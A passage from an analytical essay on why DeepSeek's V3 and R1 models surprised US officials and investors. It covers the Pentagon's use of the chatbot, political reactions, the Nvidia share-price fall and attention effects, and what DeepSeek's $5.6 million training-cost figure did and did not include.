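The Defense Department is the oddest case. *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek's chatbot for days before block* (2025), a Bloomberg report reprinted by The Star, describes two separate events. In autumn 2024, military personnel began downloading an earlier release of DeepSeek's code to their workstations. The department's security teams raised no concern because they did not realise the code had a connection to China. In late January 2025, employees used the new chatbot through Chinese servers for at least two days before the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, moved to block the website on the evening of the 28th. Some could still open it the next day.

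Bloomberg reported, citing one unnamed person, that Pentagon employees downloaded DeepSeek's code in autumn 2024 and that the staff responsible for security did not know where the software came from. The Cipher Brief describes this as use of the chatbot, and concludes that some national security practitioners knew of DeepSeek's capabilities early enough to want to see them for themselves. But the people who downloaded the code may have been programmers looking for a useful tool, with no professional interest in China. One unnamed source is thin evidence either way. If the account is accurate, a defence organisation had DeepSeek's work on its own machines for months and learned nothing from it about Chinese AI.

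Nicolas Chaillan, the founder of Ask Sage, an authorised software platform, told Bloomberg that even after the block, thousands of Defense Department staff were using DeepSeek through his product, without connecting to Chinese servers. He had a commercial reason to say so. In a letter that Senator Budd's office (2025) published in February, senators asked the department how the direct connections had affected its networks. By then their concern was leaked data, which is a separate question from whether anyone at the Pentagon had understood how good Chinese models were becoming.

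### The new administration and Congress

President Trump's first remarks on DeepSeek, at the Miami dinner for House Republicans on 27 January, were less alarmed than the phrase "wake-up call" suggests. According to the official US government transcript (govinfo, 2025), he repeatedly called a cheaper method "a positive", because American companies could spend less and get the same result. He wanted industry to be "laser-focused on competing to win". He was surprised, though, and said it was "very unusual" to hear of somebody else coming up with something: "We always have the ideas. We're always first."

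The next day a reporter asked Karoline Leavitt, his press secretary, whether the United States was falling behind or already had. She answered no, in the White House transcript, and said that Trump was confident of restoring American dominance. Other reactions that week appear in Meyer and in Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025):

| Speaker | Position | Reaction |
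|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | White House AI adviser | The AI race would be very competitive, and Trump had been right to rescind Biden's AI safety rules |
| Mark Warner | Democrat, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee | Asked whether DeepSeek was really as powerful as it claimed |
| John Cornyn | Republican senator | Had heard a suggestion that China might be lying, but thought an open model good news if it was genuine |
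| Mike Rounds | Republican senator | The country was on the right track but had to stay ahead |
| Ted Cruz | Republican, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee | Biden's AI policies had held back American leadership |

Most of these statements support something the speaker already believed. Leavitt and Cruz blamed the previous administration, and Sacks used R1 to justify a decision that Trump had made before most people had heard of the model. The statements are better evidence of how politicians wanted to present DeepSeek than of what they had known about it.

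Warner's question is more informative, because as vice chair of the Intelligence Committee he sees more classified material than almost any other member of Congress. A month after V3's release and about a week after R1's, he was publicly asking a question that programmers had been answering for themselves by downloading the models. He may have been guarded with reporters, but if the agencies had given him a confident assessment, he might have sounded more certain.

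The change of administration may have contributed to officials' surprise. R1 came out on the day of the inauguration, and many senior posts were empty. By 28 January the Senate had confirmed five of Trump's nominees for cabinet-level posts, including the director of the CIA, according to Leavitt. Her list did not include a commerce secretary, whose department administers the export controls, or a director of national intelligence.

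The National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and security policy, was in upheaval. On 22 January, two days after R1's release, the national security adviser told about 160 of its staff to work from home during a review of whether they fitted Trump's agenda, according to PBS's *White House sidelines 160 National Security Council detailees as it reviews staffing* (2025). They were career civil servants on loan from other agencies. Los Angeles Times' *White House sidelines 160 National Security Council staffers* (2025) describes them as nonpolitical experts in subjects including counter-terrorism and climate policy. In an account for Lawfare, an insider recalls coming out of a briefing that day to learn that everyone else had been fired. In 2021, by contrast, most career staff from Trump's first term stayed for weeks or months to help the Biden administration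 settle in. Leavitt said on 28 January that she had asked the council about DeepSeek that morning, six days after much of its staff had been sent home.

This must have made the first response worse, though nobody has shown that any of the 160 worked on Chinese AI. It explains much less of the surprise, because DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December, when Biden's staff still had almost four weeks in office. Warner, Cornyn, Rounds and Cruz kept their jobs after the inauguration, as did the investors and newspaper columnists.

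The surprise also lasted. On 8 April a House science subcommittee held a hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". In *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, Thierer (2025), a technology analyst at the R Street Institute, a think tank, told members that he was "as stunned as all of you". Lofgren (2025), the senior Democrat on the full committee, said that V3 and R1 had awakened many Americans, but that the committee had understood in the previous Congress that American leadership was under threat. Even if so, members could have known that China threatened the American lead in general without having heard of DeepSeek.

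### Why the knowledge did not travel

Another witness at the hearing, Tim Fist, directs technology policy at the Institute for Progress, a research organisation. Fist (2025) wrote in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, "DeepSeek's research was publicly available. Its reliance on US chips was known." Even so, its impact "caught Washington off guard". He estimated that DeepSeek's most impressive advances were comparable to American models from about eight months earlier, and he did not consider the achievement itself extraordinary. He compared the episode to 2023, when the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with a more advanced Chinese-made chip than American officials had thought possible.

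Language explains some of the gap. Liang's long interview and the admiring profiles were in Chinese, so someone who read only English would have learned little about the company's ambitions or its people. But the technical papers were in English, as were the forums where programmers discussed them. Economy and the other China specialists at her meeting in California were among the people best equipped to follow the Chinese press, yet DeepSeek surprised them. The people it did not surprise worked in AI, so following the technology seems to have mattered much more than following China.

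Western reporting on Chinese technology was also thin. Viola Zhou, who covers the industry for the news site Rest of World, told Columbia Journalism Review that foreign outlets struggle to get journalist visas and that Chinese citizens are not usually allowed to work in China as foreign correspondents. Most reporters therefore work from abroad, by telephone and by following people online. She said Chinese founders tend to avoid attention and worry that an English-language article will make their words part of a story about rivalry with America. Liang, for example, rarely gave interviews. These obstacles would have limited what reporters could learn about DeepSeek as a company, but anyone could still try its models.

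Zhou admitted to a further obstacle, which was her own belief that China's best scientists tend to end up in the United States. If a reporter who specialises in Chinese technology thought so, editors and officials probably did too, and it would have made a world-class laboratory in Hangzhou seem unlikely. DeepSeek's staff do not fit the belief. Zegart and a research assistant traced 201 of the 223 people named on five DeepSeek papers. More than half had never trained outside China, and only 49 had spent time in the United States, most of them for just a year. This may also have meant fewer former classmates and colleagues in America who could have passed on news of the company. (Zegart described the five as all the papers DeepSeek had ever produced, whereas Calvello counted more than ten before R1's. Even specialists who had studied the company afterwards disagreed about how much it had published.)

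Officials had few ways to learn what AI researchers knew. According to The Cipher Brief, US intelligence analysts must clear bureaucratic hurdles before they contact people in American industry, because the agencies treat such contact as foreign intelligence collection. The agencies also still put most of their effort into traditional security threats. An analyst who wanted to know whether DeepSeek's papers were any good could not simply ask someone at OpenAI, as a Stanford professor could in casual conversation.

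Fist thought the government lacked people who could have answered it. He noted that the median age of federal scientists and engineers was over 45, while many of those building the most capable models were in their twenties and worked almost entirely outside government. He wanted a dedicated team to assess foreign models before they made headlines, and his organisation was promoting such proposals. Buchanan's testimony counts against the strongest form of Fist's complaint, because it shows that someone in the White House had been reading the papers.

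But Fist made a narrower criticism that Buchanan's account does not answer. He wrote that Washington's first reaction relied entirely on DeepSeek's own analysis of what its models could do, because the government had not done its own. An official who had read every DeepSeek paper by January would still have had to rely on the company's claims for most of the results. Warner's question and Trump's "nobody really knows" make more sense given that reliance. V3's weights had been available since 26 December, and a government team with enough computing power could have begun testing them that day.

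## Why did share prices fall a week after the release?

Investors had a stronger reason than officials to read DeepSeek's papers, because they stood to make or lose money on the contents. Yet Nvidia's share price rose by 3.6% over the four trading days after DeepSeek released R1, and only then fell by 17% in one day. These closing prices come from StatMuse, a data website:

| Date | Close | Change on previous trading day | Event |
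|---|---|---|---|
| 26 December | $139.93 | | DeepSeek releases V3 |
| 27 December | $137.01 | −2.1% | Date of the V3 report |
| 6 January | $149.43 | +3.4% | Highest close of the period |
| 7 January | $140.14 | −6.2% | |
| 17 January | $137.71 | +3.1% | Last trading day before R1 |
| 21 January | $140.83 | +2.3% | First trading day after R1; Trump announces Stargate |
| 22 January | $147.07 | +4.4% | |
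| 23 January | $147.22 | +0.1% | |
| 24 January | $142.62 | −3.1% | |
| 27 January | $118.42 | −17.0% | First trading day after DeepSeek's app tops Apple's chart |
| 28 January | $128.99 | +8.9% | |
| 29 January | $123.70 | −4.1% | |
| 30 January | $124.65 | +0.8% | |
| 31 January | $120.07 | −3.7% | OpenAI releases o3-mini |

Nvidia's share price didn't fall much after DeepSeek released V3 either. It slipped on 27 December, but by 6 January it was 6.8% higher than on the day of the release. Some investors may have missed V3 because they were on holiday, since only 117 million Nvidia shares were traded on 26 December, the fewest of any day in these weeks. But that doesn't explain why the price kept rising after they came back.

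Investors traded 819 million Nvidia shares on 27 January. Most of the fall in Nvidia's price came before regular trading began in New York, since the stock opened at $124.80, already 12.5% below Friday's close. The selling had started in Asia, where the Japanese investment company SoftBank fell 8.3%, and moved through Europe, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff*. By the end of the day Nvidia had lost $593 billion in market value. *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025) describes this as the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street.

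### Who lost and who gained

Taboga measured price changes from the close on Friday 24 January to the close on Monday 27 January, in a study comparing this episode with the release of a later Chinese model, Kimi K3. The figures below for Broadcom, Marvell and ASML are from The Standard.

| Company or index | Business | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Marvell | Chips | −19.1% |
| Broadcom | Chips | −17.4% |
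| Nvidia | Chips | −17.0% |
| SOX | Index of chip companies | −9.1% |
| ASML | Machines for making chips | −7% |
| Alphabet | Google's parent company | −4.2% |
| Nasdaq 100 | Index, mostly of technology companies | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing; OpenAI's backer | −2.1% |
| S&P 500 | Index of large American companies | −1.5% |
| Amazon | Retail and cloud computing | +0.2% |
| Meta | Social media | +1.9% |
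| Alibaba | Chinese retail and cloud computing | +2.9% |

Taboga warns that these are unadjusted price changes, not estimates of what DeepSeek caused. Many companies were reporting their earnings that week, which could have made the falls larger or smaller. Taboga chose the dates based on when commentators said the reaction happened, and acknowledges that the exact boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. Measuring from 17 January, the last close before R1 came out, changes Nvidia's loss to 14.0%.

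*Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025), a preliminary paper by a doctoral student in Singapore, adjusts for the rest of the market. Zhao estimated how each company's shares should have moved, given the returns on the whole market, on small companies compared with large ones, and on cheap shares compared with expensive ones. From 21 to 28 January, AI developers and their hardware suppliers did 4.6% worse than expected on average. That is far less than Nvidia's fall, partly because the period includes the rebound on the 28th and partly because the average covers many companies.

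Even so, DeepSeek is very likely the main cause. Investors sold shares in companies that supply chips but kept their shares in Meta and Amazon, which are among the biggest buyers of AI chips. If they had turned against technology in general, they would have sold those shares too. This fits Taboga's view that the news was about future demand for chips.

### Why nothing happened in December

According to the efficient-market hypothesis, share prices already reflect all public information. Huberman, a finance scholar at Columbia University, points out that the claim "the price is right" is hard to study directly, because people would first have to agree on what "right" means. Economists therefore study its implications, one of which is that only news, not old facts, should move prices.

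DeepSeek published V3's training cost in December, along with a detailed account of the design that had kept it low. If cheap training was bad news for Nvidia, its shares should have fallen then. Between V3's release and 24 January they moved up or down by about 2.6% a day on average, so a small reaction could easily have gone unnoticed, but a fall close to 17% would have stood out.

Johnston (2025), an analyst at S&P Global, wrote in February that V3 drew a "delayed but market-altering response". Investors may have missed the cost figure in December, or lacked something they needed to understand it. Some may have understood it but waited to act.

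### Limited attention

Nobody can read everything that is public, so a fact can be available for months before enough people notice it to affect a price. Economists call this limited attention. They often cite EntreMed, a small American biotechnology company whose shares the economists Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev studied in 2001.

EntreMed was developing two drugs that cut off the blood supply to tumours and had made large tumours in mice disappear. The journal *Nature* published results in November 1997, and EntreMed's shares rose 28% that day to $15.25. Then, on a Sunday in May 1998, the *New York Times* ran a front-page article about the drugs. *Nature* and several newspapers, including the *Times* itself, had reported almost everything in the article more than five months earlier. EntreMed's shares had closed at about $12 on the Friday. On Monday they opened at $85 and closed at almost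 $52, up about 330%. Other biotechnology shares rose too, and EntreMed's were still above $30 three weeks later. The company's finance chief said that the *New York Times* article had made more people aware of the research and that there were no new findings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*.

DeepSeek's story followed the same pattern, including the weekend before prices moved. But it is a less clear example of prices reacting to old news, because R1 itself was new in January, whereas the *Times* article contained hardly any news. It was also harder to see what V3 meant for Nvidia, because readers had to work out how a Chinese company's computing bill might affect an American company's sales, while readers of *Nature* knew at once which company would benefit.

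EntreMed is also a single case, remembered because it was so extreme. Tetlock (2011), in *All the News That's Fit to Reprint*, looked for a similar effect across the stock market. He measured the staleness of each news story by how closely its wording resembled the previous ten stories about the same company. Share prices moved less on stale news, but the moves that did occur tended to reverse over the following week, which suggests that investors had reacted to something they should have ignored. Individual investors traded more aggressively on news when it was stale, and the reversal was larger in the shares that individuals traded most.

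Fedyk and Hodson (2019), in *When Can the Market Identify Old News?*, found that professionals also mistake old news for new, particularly when a story combines old facts from several places. They asked 41 people working in finance to rate how new each headline about an invented company was on a seven-point scale, with real headlines about other companies mixed in. Headlines with new information scored 4.52 on average. Those that repeated one earlier headline scored 2.61, and those that combined several scored 3.03, although both kinds contained the same proportion of old words. Of the participants, 72% rated the combinations as newer than the repeats.

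Fedyk and Hodson then looked for the same effect in more than 17 million articles on Bloomberg's news service from 2000 to 2014. When 10% of a company's stories were combinations instead of simple repeats, its share price moved by a further 0.13 percentage points the next day. These larger moves were more likely to reverse within a week.

Reports on DeepSeek in late January mixed old and new facts. Carew and colleagues wrote on the day of the fall that DeepSeek had launched a free assistant "last week" and said it cost a fraction as much as rival services. But the app had been available since 10 January, and the training cost figure dated from December. A fund manager reading such a report would have had no reason to suspect that some of the news was a month old.

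Still, the effects that Fedyk and Hodson measured are tiny compared with Nvidia's 17% fall. Nvidia's price also didn't reverse within a week. It recovered about half the loss on Tuesday but then slid again, and on 3 February it closed at $116.66, lower than on the day of the fall. One share in one week can't refute a statistical pattern, but it gives little support to the idea that investors merely mistook old news for new.

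Investors may also have reacted late simply because they were watching other companies. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured how closely each company's share price moved with worldwide growth in AI use. In the days around a new model from one of the leading developers, shares in the companies most exposed to AI did 1.7% better than shares in the least exposed. Releases from other developers had less effect. This fits the idea that investors watched OpenAI and Google closely and DeepSeek hardly at all, although the leading developers' models may have mattered more.

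### When people noticed

If attention explains the delay, specialists should have started talking about DeepSeek soon after 20 January and everyone else about a week later. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on this. Bluesky is a social network similar to Twitter, where users compile "starter packs", or lists of accounts for newcomers to follow. Huynh and colleagues searched for starter packs on particular subjects, checked them with a text classifier and by hand, and sorted their members into 17 groups, six with an interest in AI and eleven from academic disciplines. They recorded who followed whom and searched the members' posts between 1 January and 1 March 2025 for the word "DeepSeek".

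| Group | Members | Share who posted about DeepSeek | Small rise soon after 20 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, general | 1,322 | 21.1% | Yes |
| AI research | 1,826 | 10.7% | Yes |
| Computer science | 2,822 | 9.7% | Yes |
| Engineering | 2,411 | 7.3% | Yes |
| Economics | 3,302 | 5.1% | Little or none |
| Political science | 3,060 | 4.0% | Little or none |
| Public health | 3,535 | 3.2% | Little or none |
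| Marine biology | 1,049 | 0.4% | Little or none |

In the four groups closest to AI and computing, posts about DeepSeek increased slightly after the release. In groups further from the subject, the number of posts stayed largely flat until 27 January, when almost everyone started posting at once. This is the order to expect if people have limited attention, and it fits Manning's remark that people who followed open-weight models were not surprised.

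Huynh and colleagues also fitted an epidemic model in which people start posting either because accounts they follow are posting or because they have heard the news elsewhere. On 27 January, economists who followed nobody active on the subject started posting at about 342 times the usual rate, compared with 19 times for AI researchers. The most likely reason is that AI researchers had already been discussing DeepSeek, so their usual rate was higher. The model also estimates a reproduction number for each group, which must be above 1 for a discussion to grow through the network alone. It peaked at 1.37 for AI researchers but only 1.03 for economists, who apparently got most of their news about DeepSeek from outside Bluesky.

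These estimates are less reliable than the simple dates. The model includes an outside shock only on 27 January, so it represents the early response to R1 as spreading from user to user, when the obvious cause was the release. It also assumes that people who stop posting never start again. As a result, it overestimated the number of participants in the general AI group by a factor of about 2.4.

The sample has limits too. Starter packs favour prominent accounts, and a post containing "DeepSeek" may come from someone who has read the papers or someone repeating a joke. The search began on 1 January, so it missed the days just after V3's release. Most importantly for share prices, none of the 17 groups consisted of investors. Economists are the closest group, but those who post on Bluesky are a poor substitute for technology fund managers.

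Zhao found that American Google searches for "DeepSeek" jumped on the day of the release, then climbed steadily to a peak on 28 January, the day after share prices fell. Interest outside the specialist groups may therefore have grown more gradually than the Bluesky posts suggest, though some of the early searches must have come from programmers looking for the model. On Bluesky, the busiest 24 hours for most groups began on the day of the fall. So a good part of the attention that people remember from that week was a result of the fall rather than a cause of it.

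### What investors learned that week

Some of the delay may have been reasonable, because investors knew more on 27 January than they had in December. V3's cost showed in December that DeepSeek could train a good general-purpose model cheaply. But the most advanced American models by then were reasoning models, and investors could sensibly assume that those would still take a great deal of computing to build. R1, released on 20 January, undermined that assumption because DeepSeek had built it on V3 and it performed nearly as well as o1. This made V3's low cost more significant than it had been in December.

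This explains most of the wait between December and R1's release, but not the week that followed. DeepSeek published R1's scores and prices on 20 January, and anyone could have compared them with OpenAI's the same day. Nvidia's shares rose when trading resumed on the 21st.

Stargate may have hidden an early market reaction to R1. The plan to build enormous data centres was good news for Nvidia, which sells the chips inside them, and its shares rose 4.4% the day after Trump announced it. Share prices alone can't separate the effect of Stargate from that of R1, but without Stargate Nvidia might have risen less or even fallen, which would weaken the claim that the market ignored R1 for a week.

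Taboga places the main movement in share prices after "adoption data and third-party analyses had circulated". During that week, the small replication of R1-Zero from Hong Kong made it harder to dismiss DeepSeek's account of its training method. Many people had also tried the app by the weekend, and people more readily believe a company's claims about its own model when their colleagues have been using it.

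However, the app's popularity was very weak evidence about demand for chips. A popular app needs more of them, and Johnston thought DeepSeek's service interruptions might point to a shortage of computing power, although the company blamed attacks. Johnston also noted that many users had never paid for OpenAI's reasoning models, so they were comparing R1 with the weaker models that OpenAI offered for free. Some of the conclusions people drew that weekend were therefore wrong, or at least too favorable to DeepSeek.

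The new evidence probably made investors more willing to believe DeepSeek, but it seems too weak to justify a $593 billion fall in market value. The replication was small, and an app's rank in Apple's App Store is weak evidence of how many chips the world will buy over the next ten years.

### Waiting for other investors to sell

A fact can be widely known without being common knowledge, which requires that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. This matters to investors because the price they can sell at next month depends on what other people think by then.

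Suppose an investor read the V3 report on 26 December, decided that Nvidia was worth 15% less, and sold borrowed shares at that day's closing price, hoping to buy them back later for less. The investor would have been down 6.8% on 6 January, up 5.8% on 14 January, and down 5.2% on 23 January, three days after R1's release. The bet would not have earned the full 15% until 27 January. An investor who had to give up on one of the losing days, because clients complained or the lender wanted more security, would have lost money despite predicting the fall correctly.

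Investors who believed the report could still have had reason to wait until others were ready to sell, because they couldn't tell from the paper how many others had read it. But anyone who saw DeepSeek at number one on Apple's App Store chart on Sunday knew that other investors could see it too. By Monday morning in New York, they could also see that people in Tokyo and Amsterdam were already selling. A sudden fall at the opening of trading is what one would expect if many investors had been waiting for such a signal.

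But one would expect the same fall if most investors had first heard of DeepSeek over the weekend. The idea that informed investors were waiting for a signal to sell also has a problem. If they knew that everyone would sell on Monday, each would want to sell on Friday, and those who expected that would sell on Thursday. The fall should then have come earlier, unless nobody could tell when the signal would come. Nvidia did lose 3.1% on Friday 24 January, which might reflect some early selling. But it had moved by more than that on five of the previous 17 trading days, so the drop could easily have been ordinary variation.

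Settling the matter would require finding funds that understood V3 in December and deliberately held back. Until then, common knowledge is a good explanation of why so many people sold at once, but a weaker one of the whole delay. Explaining the delay this way requires a large group of well-informed investors, and the Bluesky evidence suggests that people outside AI and computing were barely discussing DeepSeek. The argument also applies mainly to short-term traders, because a pension fund that believed Nvidia was overpriced could have sold in December without caring what anyone else did in January.

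### Was the fall a mistake?

Confino (2025) reported in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff* that people on Wall Street were calling the reaction "overdone" by the next afternoon. In the short run they looked wrong. Nvidia's shares sank to $94.31 on 4 April and did not close above their 24 January level again until June. But they ended the year at $186.50, according to Convex Trade's *Nvidia (NVDA) in 2025*, about 31% higher than before the fall. An investor who bought at the close on 27 January and held until the end of the year made 57%, after first being down by a fifth.

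Demand for chips is a better measure than the share price, because the fear in January was that people would need fewer chips, and they bought many more. Taboga reports that Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. He attributes this to the Jevons paradox, named after a Victorian economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

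If a new method cuts the computing needed for each token to a tenth, total demand for computing falls unless people use at least ten times as many tokens. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many developers, weekly use rose from 0.53 trillion tokens when R1 came out to 7.49 trillion a year later, about 14 times as many. By July 2026 it had reached 58 trillion. Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, and part of its growth may have come from customers who previously bought elsewhere. Even so, cheaper models clearly did not create a surplus of chips.

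Selling in January 2025 was not necessarily foolish. A share price has to allow for things that may never happen, and nobody could be sure then that use would grow faster than efficiency. Suppose investors feared a collapse in demand that would halve Nvidia's value. A 17% fall would make sense if they thought that collapse was 34 percentage points more likely than they had on Friday. That is a very large change of mind over one weekend, especially when the most alarming figure was a month old. Investors seem to have had a real reason to worry about Nvidia, but to have worried too much.

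Investors may have been right about other companies. Zhao compared American firms outside the AI industry that had mentioned generative AI in their 2023 and 2024 earnings calls with those that had not. Shares in the first group did about 1.2% better between 21 and 28 January. Across 733 companies, that was worth some $200 billion, or about a third of what Nvidia lost in a day. The gains did not reverse over the following month, so at least part of the reaction looks like a sensible judgement that cheap AI would help the companies that use it.

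If the fall was mostly a mistake, however, investors' failure to react in December is less puzzling. An investor who read the V3 report that month, expected cheaper training to lead people to build and use more AI, and kept their Nvidia shares was proved right. Buchanan's colleagues at the White House seem to have been in a similar position, having read the papers and found nothing alarming. It is therefore hard to accuse investors both of overlooking V3 in December and of panicking in January. Both charges can hold only if V3 was somewhat bad news for Nvidia and justified a small fall, perhaps no bigger than the shares' ordinary daily movement.

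## What did the cost figure leave out, and what did DeepSeek not disclose?

Much of the alarm in January 2025 was about the $5.6 million training cost that DeepSeek published for V3. People could have misread that figure, for instance as the whole cost of developing the model. DeepSeek could also have misled them, by publishing a false figure or by withholding facts that would have put a true one in perspective. Either would help explain why even people who had read the papers were surprised.

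### How DeepSeek reached $5.6 million

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek counted its computing in GPU hours. A GPU hour is one AI chip working for one hour. DeepSeek used 180,000 of them for every trillion tokens of text, and it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens:

180,000 × 14.8 = 2,664,000 GPU hours

Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 hours, and the final fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took 5,000. DeepSeek then assumed that an H800 chip rents for $2 an hour:

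(2,664,000 + 119,000 + 5,000) × $2 = $5,576,000

The main stage ran on 2,048 H800s and lasted just under 55 days.

DeepSeek probably never paid such a rental bill, because it mostly runs its own data centres, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Buying the chips would have cost far more than renting them for two months. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay published two days after Nvidia's fall, Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, valued 50,000 chips of this generation at roughly $1 billion. At that price, 2,048 of them would cost about $40 million.

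Some people suspected that the figure was false. *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, tested it against V3's design. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use, or roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3. To do that in the reported time, the chips had to work at only about 23% of their theoretical speed, which is unimpressive. Epoch AI thought the reported cost was, if anything, high for such a model. Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, used general formulas to estimate that training would take about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to DeepSeek's 2.8 million.

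These checks show that the figure is plausible for a model of this design trained on this much text. They can't rule out that DeepSeek used more text because, as Amodei pointed out, outsiders can verify the size of the model but not the number of tokens. Still, 14.8 trillion tokens is an ordinary amount for a large model of the time. If DeepSeek had secretly used twice as much, the main stage would have cost about $10.7 million, still little by American standards. Nobody has produced evidence that the figure was false.

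### What the figure excludes

DeepSeek stated the main exclusion in the same paragraph as the total. The figure leaves out "the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a model to measure its contribution, and developers run many of them before settling on a design. Patel and colleagues note that multi-head latent attention, the memory-saving method that DeepSeek introduced in V2, took a team several months to develop. V3 benefited from that work, but the $5.6 million does not include the cost of it.

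The 5,000 hours for V3's last stage are another example. DeepSeek used an internal R1 model to produce some of the training material for that stage, but 5,000 hours can hardly include training the internal model as well. When DeepSeek finally published the computing behind the released R1, in the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* in September 2025, it came to almost 30 times as much:

| Stage | Chips and time | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
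|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 H800s for about 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Preparing examples for fine-tuning | | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 H800s for about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Adding this to V3's cost gives about $5.9 million to get from raw text to R1, again excluding experiments. DeepSeek says it first tried its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older A100 chips, but gives no cost for that.

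The original R1 paper did not disclose how much computing the training took. Patel and colleagues argued that this was deliberate, because the number would have revealed that DeepSeek had more chips than it wanted people to think. The $294,000 figure doesn't support that argument. Training R1-Zero and R1 together took a quarter of the chips used for V3, for less than 12 days. DeepSeek reported the $294,000 figure itself, but outsiders had already reached a similar conclusion. In January, Epoch AI estimated a cost of about $1 million from the details in the paper and said the true figure might well be lower or higher. It had assumed that DeepSeek generated far more answers per training step and used its chips much more efficiently than it did, so the errors partly cancelled out.

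### Comparing like with like

People's main mistake was to compare the $5.6 million with sums that covered far more than one training run. Amodei objected to the claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. Those billions were whole companies' spending on chips, staff, research and serving customers. IGCC, a University of California research institute, asked whether the hundreds of billions of dollars in investments that American companies had announced were a mistake if DeepSeek could manage "at a fraction of the cost". But much of that money was for data centres that would train many future models and run them for customers.

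The proper comparison is with other final-run costs. The AI Index, in its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, an annual survey from Stanford University, gives estimates based on what the computing would have cost to rent, which is also how DeepSeek priced V3:

| Model | Developer | Year | Estimated final-run cost | Multiple of V3's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Meta | 2023 | $3 million | 0.5 |
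| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | $79 million | 14 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | 2023 | $192 million | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 2024 | $170 million | 30 |
| Grok-2 | xAI | 2024 | $107 million | 19 |

These are outside estimates and could be well off. For example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, though he may have been counting more than the final training run. Even so, by the table's estimates, the large American models cost 14 to 34 times as much as V3. That gap is large, but far smaller than the factor of hundreds or thousands that people got by comparing V3's cost with company budgets.

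Llama 2's final training run had also cost a few million dollars, but V3 stood out for how well it performed for the money. Epoch AI found that Llama 3 70B, another Meta model, took about twice as much computing to train as V3 and did significantly worse on tests. Epoch AI attributed the difference mostly to V3's better design.

Some commentators made the right comparison at the time. In a Carnegie Endowment podcast (2025), Sam Winter-Levy said that V3 had used about 2,000 chips, while Meta had used more than 16,000 for its latest system, and that V3 had cost about a tenth as much or less.

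Others overcorrected. Bank of America called the $5.58 million claim "misleading" because it left out research and experiments, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. That is a fair criticism of how people were using the number, but DeepSeek had stated the omission itself. Deccan Herald's *How much did it cost to train DeepSeek* presented an early SemiAnalysis estimate of $1.3 billion as a challenge to the $6 million. But the $1.3 billion was the estimated amount DeepSeek had spent on all its servers, which could be used for much more than training V3.

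R1's low price added to the confusion because many people took it to mean that DeepSeek's costs were equally low. Epoch AI thought most of the gap between R1's price and o1's was probably OpenAI's profit margin, since DeepSeek seemed to be selling R1 for little more than it cost to run.

### Was V3 unusually cheap for its date?

The AI Index table compares V3 with models up to two years older, and better designs and chips make it cheaper each year to train a model to a given level of ability. Amodei argued that V3's cost was roughly in line with this trend.

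He guessed that the cost of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, so by his estimate an equally good model should have cost a third or a quarter as much by the end of 2024. He considered V3 somewhat worse than Sonnet, enough to halve the expected cost. If V3 had cost an eighth as much as the American models of a year earlier, it would therefore only have been on trend. He concluded that V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

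The argument is only as good as the numbers in it, and several are rough. Suppose that "a few $10M's" means $30 million and that the two models were a year apart. V3's expected cost would then be:

| Fall in cost per year | If V3 equals Sonnet | If V3 is worse, as Amodei thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1.68-fold | $17.9 million | $8.9 million |
| 4-fold | $7.5 million | $3.8 million |
| 10-fold | $3.0 million | $1.5 million |

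The actual figure was $5.6 million. If costs fell fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated, V3 was close to the trend whether or not it was as good as Sonnet. At the 1.68-fold rate his team had estimated in 2020, it was well ahead. But that estimate covered only better algorithms, not better hardware, and he thought progress had sped up since. Patel and colleagues also cite estimates of about fourfold a year, and mention tenfold as Amodei's more optimistic view. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei put V3 only seven to ten months behind the American models. A shorter gap makes V3 look slightly more impressive, because costs had less time to fall.

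Amodei also had reasons to play V3 down, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he wrote his essay mainly to defend export controls. But he called V3 "the real innovation" and said that people should have noticed it in December, as Anthropic had. Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, also found the reported cost consistent with the long-run trend.

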